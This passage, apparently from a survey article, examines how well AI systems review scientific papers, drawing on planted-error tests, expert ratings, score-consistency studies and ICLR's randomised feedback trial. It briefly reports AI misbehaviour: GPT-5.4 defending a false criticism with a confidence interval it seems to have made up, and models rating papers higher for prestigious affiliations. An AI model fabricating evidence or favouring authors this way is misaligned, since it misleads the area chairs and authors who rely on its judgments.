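Zubeldia and colleagues also gave their systems the 30 original papers. For most systems, less than 10% of the reported flaws were clearly false. Skepthical had the best balance, with about three false reports out of 106 in astrophysics and four out of 99 in machine learning. Among the leading models, the rates of false reports were highest with the long prompt on machine learning papers, at 11.5% to 22.7%.

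The rate of false reports can rise even when their number falls. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 12 false reports out of 131 (9%) with the short prompt and 9 out of 69 (13%) with the long one. An area chair would have had fewer false reports to deal with under the long prompt, but the rate rose because that prompt also removed many correct but general criticisms.

Claims about mathematics were the least reliable. For the leading systems, 30% of these claims were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms. An area chair should therefore be especially cautious when an AI reviewer reports a mistake in an equation.

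These rates are less certain than the shares of errors found, because nobody had a list of the real flaws in the original papers. Three LLMs judged the general criticisms, and their verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 when the same kind of panel decided whether a review had found a planted error. For mathematical claims, the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module as the judge, which could have made Skepthical look more accurate than it was. The rates also leave out ambiguous cases and reports too tentative to count as clear accusations.

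Other studies suggest that false alarms are a practical problem. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers while finding its 71 errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right. When Nguyen and colleagues offered an AI reviewer to the public, users disliked 283 of its comments. An LLM classified 109 of these as false alarms and 49 as trivial. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so these numbers are a better measure of what annoyed them than of how often the system was wrong.

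### Whether planted errors are a fair test

Some planted errors are too minor to count as real mistakes. Two people independently examined 35 of the changes in the AAAI benchmark and agreed that 22 were mistakes a reviewer should mention. They considered nine too minor and disagreed about the other four. In each of the presentation and significance categories, they agreed that only three of seven changes were worth mentioning. The AI system had its lowest scores in these two categories, at 57% and 45%. It may have missed some serious problems there, but it may also have been right to ignore changes that did little harm. Nguyen and colleagues checked their own test and judged 33 of 40 planted errors valid, a higher share than in the AAAI benchmark.

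Planted errors can also be unusually easy to spot. People who read 50 of Teo and colleagues' contradictions thought that 34% did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an LLM asked to invent errors may choose the kinds that LLMs notice.

A planted error also differs from an honest one because it usually conflicts with the rest of the paper, which the researchers left unchanged. A reviewer can therefore find it by looking for inconsistencies. Authors who believe a false lemma will write the whole paper to agree with it, so finding that error requires knowing, or working out, that the lemma is false.

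Using an LLM as judge seems to be a smaller problem. Teo and colleagues found that their judge almost never credited a review with finding an error in an unaltered paper, and recognised 87% of the reviews that did find the error, so it probably made their system look slightly worse than it was. People who checked 40 verdicts from the AAAI benchmark disputed only one. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a less accurate judge, which was right 88% of the time when it decided that a review had found the planted error. Its mistakes happened when a review criticised the right topic without identifying the actual flaw, and such a review would also mislead an area chair in a hurry.

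Finally, the original papers also contain mistakes, as *To Err Is Human* showed for published AI papers. An error reported in an unaltered paper may therefore be real, so researchers have to investigate each report before calling it a false alarm. Real mistakes can also lower the share of planted errors found. Reviewer3 usually makes only five to ten comments per paper, and Nguyen and colleagues think this helps explain its low score in their test. If it used those comments on more serious original mistakes, its score would fall even though a good reviewer should prioritize those mistakes.

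### Errors that authors made themselves

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using papers whose authors later admitted a mistake. Teo and colleagues tried this with withdrawn papers, mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics. Their system had found over 70% of contradictions in main claims, but it raised a concern similar to the authors' stated reason for withdrawal in only 26% of cases and matched that reason exactly in 16%.

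Part of the drop comes from the answer key. The only detail in one notice was that Lemma 9 contained a flaw. The AI review had raised doubts about the proof of Lemma 9, but the stricter judge did not count this as a match. The system was also designed for machine learning papers, and it examined at most ten pages of main text, so it could not have found an error past that point in a long proof.

Jayaram and colleagues got much better results with a newer model and a narrower set of errors. They used 26 mathematics and computer science papers from the collection in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, with 29 errors in equations or proofs that had led to corrections or retractions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of the errors when given a single request. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which divides a paper into sections and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 90%. In a paper on Banach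 spaces, Gemini accepted a false claim when given a single request, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. A person checked every grade, which makes the result more convincing than one graded only by an LLM.

The 90% is probably still too optimistic a forecast for new submissions. Jayaram and colleagues deliberately selected clearly verifiable errors. The model may have seen some of the corrections during training, and PAT normally uses Google Search in its last step, which could turn up a retraction notice. Teo and colleagues turned off their system's literature search for this reason. The PAT test also did not measure false alarms, and authors who used the tool before submitting to conferences complained that it sometimes rejected correct proofs.

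Every test of this kind leaves out errors that nobody has discovered yet. If AI reviewers and human experts tend to overlook the same errors, the test will omit them and the AI will appear more reliable than it is.

### Can a list of errors measure a paper's value?

Nguyen and colleagues offer some evidence that a conference could use a good error-finder to rank papers. They compared papers that had done well in citations, awards or review scores with papers that had done badly. Their best system made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But they chose papers from the extremes, and they acknowledge that their measures of quality are noisy.

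In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) objects to this way of using AI. Hullman distinguishes *integrity filtering*, which checks whether a paper is what it claims to be, from *epistemic filtering*, which tries to judge its scientific worth from signs that a machine can detect. Integrity filtering looks for problems such as fake citations and results that the paper's own code cannot reproduce. Epistemic filtering uses signs such as preregistration, statistical significance, or whether a result holds up when other researchers repeat the study. Hullman examined 23 recent papers that link detectable signs to research quality and argues that this literature often moves from integrity filtering to epistemic filtering without justification.

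Repeating a study is not a reliable test of whether its claim is true. If a model beats its competitors because some of the test questions were in its training data, other researchers who repeat the experiment with the same data will get the same result, but the claim that the model is better will still be false. A real improvement may also fail to reappear if the benchmark is too small to measure it reliably. New ideas can also look worse than established ones at first. Hullman's example is Copernicus, whose model of the solar system was initially less accurate than the Earth-centred one it eventually replaced.

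Filters also change what researchers do. If a conference rewards papers for passing certain checks, authors have a reason to spend more time on those checks and less on things that are harder to measure, such as better theory. Hullman adds in a blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, that this can happen even when the checks are only meant to inform human reviewers. Hullman also doesn't think that human oversight solves the problem. Reviewers who are short of time tend to rely too heavily on the information they are given, and if a tool's designers can't explain what a warning means for a paper's quality, the average reviewer probably can't either.

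Finding errors is still useful despite this objection. If the central proof in a paper is wrong, the authors and the area chair need to know, however original the idea is. Hullman opposes a ban on AI in reviewing and accepts that AI is well suited to basic integrity checks. Most of the errors planted by Zubeldia and colleagues are close to what such checks look for, since they concern whether equations, numbers and citations are right. Zubeldia and colleagues state that their test does not measure novelty, significance or the overall quality of a review. The significance category in the AAAI benchmark is more open to Hullman's criticism, because people often disagree about what counts as an error there.

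Hullman asks designers to state what each signal is supposed to be evidence of, which decision it should affect, and when it is likely to mislead. This is fairly easy for a report of a wrong sign in an equation. The report is evidence about that equation, and the area chair should find out whether the main result depends on it. It is much harder to say what an area chair should conclude from 20 correct but minor criticisms of one paper and three of another. The first paper may be worse, or it may just be longer and contain more equations.

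## Expert ratings of AI criticisms, and how alike AI reviewers are

Planting an error in a paper tests whether an AI reviewer finds that particular flaw, but an area chair also has to decide whether the rest of the review is worth reading. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, published in May 2026, Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate individual criticisms that AI and human reviewers had made of the same papers. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*.

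### Three questions about each criticism

The papers came from the physical, biological and health sciences. Each had public human reviews and a public copy of the original manuscript, so the AI reviewers could read what the human reviewers had read. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro as the AI reviewers. The models could open the supplementary files, run the papers' code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. Their instructions limited them to five criticisms, all of them significant.

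The experts, about half of them faculty members, chose papers they felt qualified to judge. They answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? An expert with even a slight doubt had to answer no.
2. If it is correct, is it significant? The options were significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) and not significant.
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer support it with enough evidence?

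A criticism passed in full if an expert judged it correct, significant and well supported. Experts assessed correctness first and skipped the other two questions if they judged the criticism incorrect, so an incorrect criticism could not earn credit for sounding important or quoting the paper at length.

One of the papers projected future air pollution in China. Climate models are known to underestimate fine-particle pollution there, and Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the authors had not corrected for this. The expert pointed to a passage in which the authors adjust the models' output to match observations, so the criticism failed the first question. An area chair who knew about the problem with the models but had not read the methods section would probably have believed the criticism.

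### More mistakes, but more important points

The table compares the AI reviewers with the human reviewers whom the experts rated best and worst on each paper. The significance scores run from 0 to 2 and cover only correct criticisms. The evidence column covers only correct criticisms that were at least marginally significant.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Passed in full |
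|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 made incorrect or unclear criticisms nearly twice as often as the top-rated human (13.8% against 7.7%), but more of its correct criticisms mattered. Its lead in full passes is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could be anywhere from 3 to 20 percentage points. The other two models did about as well as the top-rated human on this measure.

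The limit of five criticisms probably helped the AI reviewers, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter standard for them. A reviewer who reports only the most serious problems should have a higher share of significant criticisms than one who also lists typos. Human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average and AI reviews 4.2. In total, the experts gave 544 full passes to the top-rated humans and 259 to GPT-5.2. An author revising a paper would probably get more from the human review, though an area chair in a hurry may prefer the shorter list.

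The experts were also less impressed by the AI reviews as a whole. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one in 48.6% of cases. For each of the other models, the figure was less than a third. All 82 papers were eventually published, so the study provides little evidence of how well AI reviewers criticise papers that deserve rejection.

About 26% of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review. The experts rated 82% of these correct, about the same share as for the other AI criticisms. They were somewhat less likely to consider them highly significant (58% against 64%). A conference that added an AI reviewer to its human ones could therefore expect some valid new points.

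### What the AI reviewers got wrong

Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of the experts' comments into 16 kinds of weakness in the AI reviews. The most common, with 54 comments, was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant for this paper, because CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keeps those details internally and does not expect authors to publish them.

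In another 46 comments, experts objected to excessive demands, and in 37 they objected to claims that something was missing when the paper contained it, as in the pollution example. The researchers attribute these false claims to details that can be lost when an agent has read more than it can hold at once and summarises the material. Experts also complained that the three models repeated one another (28 comments) and that their reviews were vague or wordy (24).

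Anyone willing to search the manuscript can find a calibration procedure that an AI has overlooked, but it takes knowledge of how particle physicists work to tell that a reasonable-sounding request for more documentation is out of place. Area chairs may lack that knowledge, since they often handle papers outside their specialty.

The experts praised the AI reviewers most often for their attention to statistics (45 comments) and for reading the authors' code (28). In a paper on modelling electrons with neural networks, GPT-5.2 noticed that a formula in the main text did not match the published algorithm. The expert was impressed and admitted to rarely inspecting code because it takes so long. An overseer would find such a criticism hard to check for the same reason.

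### How reliable the experts were

For 27 of the papers, a second expert independently rated all 908 criticisms. The two experts agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but most of the criticisms were correct, so two people who approved nearly everything would also agree most of the time. At least one expert called 165 criticisms incorrect, and both did for only 36. When one expert rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only about 36% of the time.

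The experts agreed more about AI mistakes than about human ones. The published figures imply that when the first expert rejected an AI criticism, the second agreed about half the time, compared with only about a fifth of the time for human criticisms. AI criticisms may be easier to check because they followed a fixed format, with a definite claim and supporting quotations.

Kim and colleagues describe the experts' agreement on correctness as almost perfect, based on a score of 0.82 on a statistic called Gwet's AC1. The more familiar Cohen's kappa gives 0.28. Both correct for agreement by chance, and the researchers prefer AC1 because kappa can be misleadingly low when almost all ratings fall into one category. AC1 is a reasonable choice for describing the ratings as a whole, but an overseer needs to recognise the rare criticisms that are wrong, and the experts often disagreed on these.

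The experts agreed even less about significance, choosing the same rating out of three 59.9% of the time. The share of full passes depends heavily on the significance ratings. Random disagreement should largely average out over 82 papers, so it is unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's lead. A preference shared by most experts, such as for detailed and confident criticisms, would not average out.

The rating sheets also labelled which criticisms came from AI, so the study cannot show whether the experts would have recognised them unaided, or whether the labels made the experts harsher or more lenient. Some other comparisons hid this information. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) cites a study in which two editors of a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who had written them. The editors preferred the AI reviews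 on five of seven criteria. The paper also cites a comparison of reviews of 119 *BMJ Open* articles, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

In their own study, King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 draft papers that paid experts had already reviewed for a Harvard service. Judges who did not know which review was which preferred the AI reviews on every measure. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. The difference may come from the newer model or from the choice of judges. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, did most of the judging, and former journal editors judged only a sample.

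Kim and colleagues' experts worked under much better conditions than an area chair. They had at least a month and spent an average of about seven minutes per rating, including the time to read the paper. At that pace, an area chair with 50 reviews of five criticisms each would need about 30 hours. Even these experts could not check everything. One accepted three of Gemini's criticisms of a paper but admitted to being "not an expert in this analysis procedure". Another could confirm an AI's claim about an earlier paper with certainty because they had written that paper.

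### AI models as judges of criticisms

If AI models could rate criticisms as well as experts do, a conference could use one AI to check another. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on the 908 criticisms that two experts had rated. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the first expert about correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the second expert did. On significance and evidence, all three models came within about six percentage points of the rate at which the experts agreed with each other.

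These results are less impressive than they look, because a judge that called every criticism correct would have matched the experts about 89% of the time while catching no mistakes. The criticisms on which both experts agreed are a better test. GPT-5.4 caught 23 of the 36 that both rejected, but it also rejected 41 of the 743 that both accepted. It could help an area chair decide what to check, but most of its rejections in this group were wrong.

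GPT-5.4 was more likely to accept a false criticism if an AI wrote it. AI reviewers wrote 10 of the 13 false criticisms it accepted, and the researchers suggest that their precise technical language was the reason. One of the 10 was Claude's complaint about the pollution bias in climate models. GPT-5.4 defended it by citing a confidence interval whose lower bound was above its upper bound, an error it seems to have made up. It was stricter with human reviewers and rejected some of their valid points because the wording was vague or informal.

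Kim and colleagues also built a benchmark in which an AI judge replaces the experts. The judge gave full passes to 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, compared with 60.0% from the human experts. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the two rates differed by only three percentage points. The benchmark used slightly fewer papers and a later version of the agent software, but this seems unlikely to explain why the gap was so much larger for GPT-5.2. The researchers warn that a judge may be biased when it rates reviews by a model from its own family.

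Any two AI judges gave the same significance rating to between 85% and 89% of criticisms, while an AI judge and a human expert agreed on 54% to 65%. The researchers have no direct evidence on whether the AI judges' shared standard is better or worse than the experts'. An area chair who consulted all three AI judges would usually get the same rating from each, even for criticisms that specialists disagree about.

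The models were also not good at predicting which criticisms would divide the experts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right one of ten possible combinations of agreement and disagreement about 30% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 44% of the time. Always guessing the most common combination would have been right 33% of the time. A conference that wanted to send only the disputed criticisms to people could not yet rely on these models to find them.

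### How much AI reviewers overlap

The AI reviewers also resembled one another in what they criticised. Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as alike if both were the same complaint about the same part of a paper. Of the pairs from two different AI models, 21% were alike, compared with 3% of pairs from two human reviewers and 5% of pairs from a human and an AI. GPT-5.4 compared the 65,704 pairs. In a test, it wrongly matched about 3% of the pairs that differed. The researchers corrected for this, but the true figure for two human reviewers could still be anywhere from 0% to 8%.

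The figures of 21% and 3% exaggerate how much more alike the AI reviews are, because the percentage of matching pairs tends to fall as reviews make more criticisms. Two reviews that make the same four criticisms contain 16 possible pairs, of which four match, or 25%. If they make the same nine criticisms, nine of 81 pairs match, or 11%. The AI reviews had about four criticisms each and the human ones about nine. On average, each AI criticism matched about 0.9 criticisms in another model's review, and each human criticism matched about 0.3 in another person's. By this measure, the AI reviewers overlapped about three times as much as the human ones, rather than the seven times implied by the percentages.

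Some of this overlap is desirable. All three models had the same instructions to report the most serious problems, and if a paper has one glaring flaw, every good reviewer should mention it. But overlap reduces the benefit of adding reviewers. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, roughly as many as another human did. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%, about as many as two would have if their choices had been independent. Three independent reviewers would have raised about 61%. The three AI reviewers criticised 83% of the parts of a paper that the human reviewers had criticised, but often for a different reason.

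Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared whole reviews instead of single criticisms. They used a language model to turn each review into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. For 60 ICLR 2026 papers, the average similarity between reviews of the same paper was 0.88 for AI reviews and 0.81 for human reviews.

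AI reviews of different papers were also more alike than human reviews were, with an average similarity of 0.65 for GPT-5.1 and 0.55 for Claude, compared with 0.47 for human reviewers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while no human phrase appeared in even 1%. An area chair learns little about a particular paper from a question that fits almost any paper.

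The difference was much smaller among the 75,800 reviews that ICLR 2026 received. The average similarity across papers was 0.486 for reviews that a detector labelled fully AI-generated, and 0.467 for the rest. Reviewers may have used a variety of models and prompts, and some reviews in the second group may have been partly AI-written. The measure mixes wording with substance, so two AI reviews could score as similar partly because they share a style. Shared style does not seem to be the whole explanation, since the difference between AI and human reviews of the same paper grew when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions.

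### Do AI reviewers give the same score twice?

*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on an October 2026 study from the University of Auckland. Zongrui Yang's team had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. Two other models did so for just over 30%.

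Voss considers this a failure at a reviewer's most basic task, which seems too harsh, because requiring ten identical scores is a demanding test. A model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would pass it for only about 54% of papers. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers. By comparison, the variation that Arbuzov and colleagues found at ICLR 2025 implies that two human reviewers of the same paper differed by about 1.6 points on average. That comparison favours the AI, because it compares repeated scores from one model with scores from two different people.

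Repeatability is useful because a paper's outcome should not depend on when someone ran the program, but a consistent reviewer may still be unable to tell good papers from bad ones. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compares six AI reviewers on 150 papers. One of them, Jev, changed its rating between two reviews of a paper only about 5% of the time. It also rated 99% of the papers a weak accept or better, so a conference could not use its verdicts to choose papers. ICLR 2026, for comparison, accepted 27.4% of its submissions.

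An AI reviewer's scores can also be consistent but insensitive to errors. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), a Claude Opus model estimated each paper's rank among all submissions on a scale from 0 to 100. Two reviews of the same paper differed by an average of 2.0 points. Inserting one wrong number lowered a paper's score by an average of only 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance, and inserting five lowered it by 3.3. An area chair who saw only the score could not have noticed the single error.

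Repeating a review and averaging the scores reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent tendency to be too generous. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) shows this with a small older model, GPT-4o mini, which judged 232 papers from their abstracts. When the threshold for acceptance was fixed at a score of 6, the model's verdicts matched the real decisions barely more often than chance. Averaging up to five runs made no difference, because the scores stayed in the same range.

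### When similar scores reflect shared error

Using several models should cancel out the peculiarities of each, but not the errors they share. Baumann and colleagues found that the scores of two AI reviewers correlated at 0.49, while an AI score and a human score correlated at only 0.15. The AI reviewers therefore shared some basis for their scores that human reviewers did not. Part of that basis may have been generosity towards particular kinds of paper. GPT-5.1's scores averaged 7.3 and Claude's 6.1, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers.

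These correlations show how much a panel can gain from more members. If all the AI reviewers are equally good and equally alike, the correlation between their average score and one human's score is

*r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)s))*

where *n* is the number of AI reviewers, *r* is the correlation between one AI and one human, and *s* is the correlation between two AIs. Human reviewers provide a useful comparison. Arbuzov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between two people's scores at ICLR 2025 before any discussion, so one more person predicted a human score no better than an AI did. For the human panel, both *r* and *s* are 0.15.

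| Reviewers in the panel | AI panel and one human | Human panel and another human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| No limit | 0.21 | 0.39 |

The two panels start out equal, but the human panel improves much more as reviewers are added because its members' errors are less alike. Eight AI reviewers do worse than three people. But the AI panel would look more reliable to an area chair because its members' scores would be closer together.

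These numbers depend on the AI system. The correlation of 0.15 is imprecise because it comes from only 60 papers. Jiang and Ng reported 0.42 for their AI reviewer, presumably in part because they had fitted its scoring formula to the human scores of 150 other ICLR papers. With 0.42 in place of 0.15, an unlimited AI panel would reach 0.60.

Human scores also predicted acceptance better than AI scores in both studies. In Jiang and Ng's study, an accepted paper had a higher score than a rejected one 84% of the time using one human score and 75% of the time using their AI's score, but the human score had helped decide which papers ICLR accepted. Baumann and colleagues used AI-generated reviews that reviewers had submitted to ICLR 2026, so area chairs could see both the human and AI reviews. The equivalent figures were 82% for average human scores and 71% for average AI scores. The papers probably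 had more human reviews than AI ones, which would have made the human average less noisy.

None of this proves that the AI reviewers were wrong where they differed from people. *Justice in Judgment* gives clearer evidence of error, because it varied only details about the author, which should not affect a paper's rating. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 252 ICLR 2025 papers. All nine gave higher ratings more often when the author came from a highly ranked university. For accepted papers, GPT-4o mini favoured the higher-ranked university in 15% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 6%, with ties in the rest. Since the papers were otherwise identical, the difference can only be bias, and averaging the nine models' ratings would not remove it.

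The models were small and are now old, and a conference that hides authors' names would avoid this bias. Other shared biases may be harder to avoid because they concern the paper itself. For example, Baumann and colleagues found that changes in presentation alone can raise the scores AI reviewers give a paper.

### What a panel of AI reviewers adds

In a December 2026 test, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different companies review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). Together, the models did not mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Their combined ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as the combined ratings of 2.4 to 3 people would have. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but not closer to the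 human ratings.

The researchers also had nine AI models act as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. The human reviews had an advantage, since the conference had based its decisions on them. The study also gave the AI panel no credit for valid criticisms that people had missed. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat unanimity among AI reviewers as strong evidence. In one case, all nine models recommended a paper that the conference had rejected, but most agreed with the rejection after reading the human reviews.

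A panel looks more useful for finding definite errors. In Litvak's test, all the systems together found about 30% more planted errors than the best one alone. Zubeldia and colleagues found that their systems tended to do well or badly on the same papers, but the average correlation between their detection rates was 0.39, which leaves room for one system to catch errors that another misses. An area chair can often check a reported error against the paper, no matter how many models reported it, but has no comparable way to check a judgment that the paper is insignificant, even when several models agree.

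It is also hard to tell from the panel's own output how many good papers it has missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) works through an imaginary conference with 1,000 submissions. Three AI reviewers nominate 200 of them, and human experts accept 120 of those. The number of good papers the panel overlooked can be estimated from the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate. The first reviewer alone nominated 30 of these, the second alone nominated 30, and both nominated six.

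The first reviewer nominated six of the second's 36 papers, or one in six. If the two chose independently, the first should also have nominated one in six of the good papers that the second missed. The 30 papers that only the first nominated would then be a sixth of 180 such papers, leaving 150 that nobody nominated. If the reviewers tend to like the same papers, as AI reviewers do, the panel missed more than 150. It has found at most 120 of 270 good papers, or 44%, even though the experts accepted most of its nominations.

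The conference could learn more by having experts read a random sample of the 800 papers the panel passed over than by adding a fourth AI reviewer similar to the first three. With a sample of 192, it could estimate the share of good papers among the 800 to within five percentage points. The fourth reviewer would find at most 30 more good papers and would not show how many the panel was still missing.

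## Randomised trials of AI help for reviewers

An AI reviewer that is good at finding errors may still be of little help to the person who consults it, who might ignore its correct warnings or repeat its mistakes. A conference can test whether AI help improves human reviews by offering it to reviewers chosen at random. Random assignment tends to spread careful and careless reviewers evenly between those offered help and those not, so any clear difference between the two groups' reviews is probably due to the help. ICLR ran such a trial for its 2025 conference, and ICML and NeurIPS ran others in 2026.

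The difficulty is deciding which reviews are better. Organisers usually ask other researchers to rate them, but such ratings can be misleading.

### Why ratings of reviews are a doubtful measure

In the padding experiment, run at NeurIPS 2022, raters preferred reviews with useless extra text. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, padded ten reviews of ten papers, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 volunteers to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. The volunteers had all served as reviewers or area chairs at the conference, but not on the paper in question, and nobody told them the experiment was about length.

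The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. If one rating of each version is picked at random, the padded version's rating is higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The 124 area chairs also rated the padded reviews higher, but by a smaller average of 0.39 points. The largest effect was on ratings of whether the review covered everything it should, where the padded versions scored 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale despite covering nothing new.

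Ratings of reviews also vary a lot between raters. Goldberg and colleagues collected more than 24,000 ordinary ratings, fitted the same three-part model that Cortes and Lawrence had used for papers, and estimated that only about a third of the variation in one person's ratings comes from quality that raters agree on. Authors are also unreliable judges. They rated reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.4 points higher than reviews that recommended rejecting it, even when the reviews were similar in length and other people had rated them about equally.

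A large trial averages out random disagreement but not the preference for longer reviews. This preference favours AI help if the help makes reviews longer, as it usually does. In a summary of the study, written under the same title for a congress on peer review, Goldberg and colleagues warn that this bias can make LLMs look more effective than they are, and cite the ICLR trial as a case where it matters.

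Ratings do carry some information. Goldberg and colleagues mention a medical study in which editors rated reviews of an invented manuscript with known flaws. The ratings correlated somewhat with the number of flaws each reviewer had reported. A large improvement in ratings with no change in review length would therefore be encouraging, but none of the later trials found one.

### The feedback system at ICLR 2025

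ICLR's trial used AI to comment on reviews, not on papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) designed a system to look for vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. They did not want it to suggest new criticisms.

1. A reviewer submitted a review. The system waited an hour, in case the reviewer wanted to correct typos, and then read the review and the paper, but not the scores.
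2. Two LLMs separately picked out problematic comments in the review and wrote feedback on each.
3. A third LLM merged their lists.
4. A fourth removed feedback that was inaccurate, unclear or nitpicking.
5. A fifth matched each remaining piece of feedback to the reviewer's comment it was about.
6. An LLM ran four "reliability tests" on the result. If it failed any of them, the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing.
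7. The reviewer received the feedback and could revise the review or do nothing. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see it.

All five LLMs were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with different instructions. Each review took about a minute to process and cost around 50 cents.

The reliability tests checked whether the feedback made a constructive suggestion, addressed the reviewer, did more than restate the reviewer's words, and had the right format. They did not check whether the feedback was correct about the paper, which was left to the fourth LLM and then to the reviewer.

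The system seldom told reviewers that they had misunderstood something, because the researchers had instructed it to do so only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. Nearly half of its feedback asked reviewers to make a concern about methods more specific. The trial therefore mainly tested whether an AI can get people to explain their criticisms better, and provides much less evidence about whether it can get them to correct mistaken ones.

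### How reviewers responded

Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which all, half or none of the reviews would go through the system. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. In the feedback group, 18,946 reviews received feedback. The system classified 2,692 as needing none, and its feedback on the other 829 failed the tests.

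Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group, so about a third of the revisions would probably have happened anyway. The 26.6% excludes reviews that the system selected but did not comment on. Even if none of those reviews were revised, the rate for the whole feedback group would be 22.4%, so offering feedback raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points, which is the trial's most solid result.

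Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 of the system's 69,836 suggestions, leaving more than four in five unused. The count is approximate because the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the feedback, to compare the reviews before and after revision.

In the published examples, reviewers adopted the feedback in different ways. One reviewer had complained that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. When the system asked why that was a problem, the reviewer added a paragraph on two earlier papers that had managed without the assumption, and suggested what the authors could explain. Another had asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of AI models. The system pointed out that the paper already gave results for one Llama model, so the reviewer asked about a newer one instead. A third had objected that a paper covered only image classification.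 The system offered two sample questions about other visual tasks, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word.

In the first case, the AI drew out knowledge the reviewer already had. In the third, the authors received an AI's questions under a person's name, although the researchers had tried to avoid supplying new ideas. The count of 12,222 includes both cases without distinguishing them.

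To judge quality, Thakkar and colleagues showed two AI researchers the original and revised versions of reviews without saying which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. Zou and Thakkar present this as an improvement in 89% of cases in their ICLR blog post, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*. However, all the cases came from reviewers who had received three or four pieces of feedback and adopted more than 60% of them, whereas most recipients changed nothing. The comparison also had no control group of reviewers who revised their work without AI feedback, which probably would have improved their reviews too.

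Length may have helped the revised versions, since reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result. In the NeurIPS experiment, nearly 500 words of padding produced a win rate of only 64%, and judges who see both versions together can tell whether the new text adds anything. However, judges can prefer a clearer criticism without knowing whether it is true.

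### Discussion, scores and acceptance

The trial's other comparisons use the full randomised groups, so they are better evidence of cause and effect. Reviews in the feedback group grew by 14 words more than those in the control group. Authors then wrote rebuttals 6% longer (855 words against 807), and reviewers' replies were 5.5% longer (116 words against 110).

Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement. They may be right, but authors also write more when reviewers ask for more, and some of the added requests came from the AI. At NeurIPS 2021, discussion did little to increase agreement between separate committees, so longer discussions do not necessarily lead to better decisions.

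Feedback had little effect on scores. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers in the feedback group changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% in the control group, and the average change did not differ significantly. During the rebuttal period the figures were 31.7% and 30.6%.

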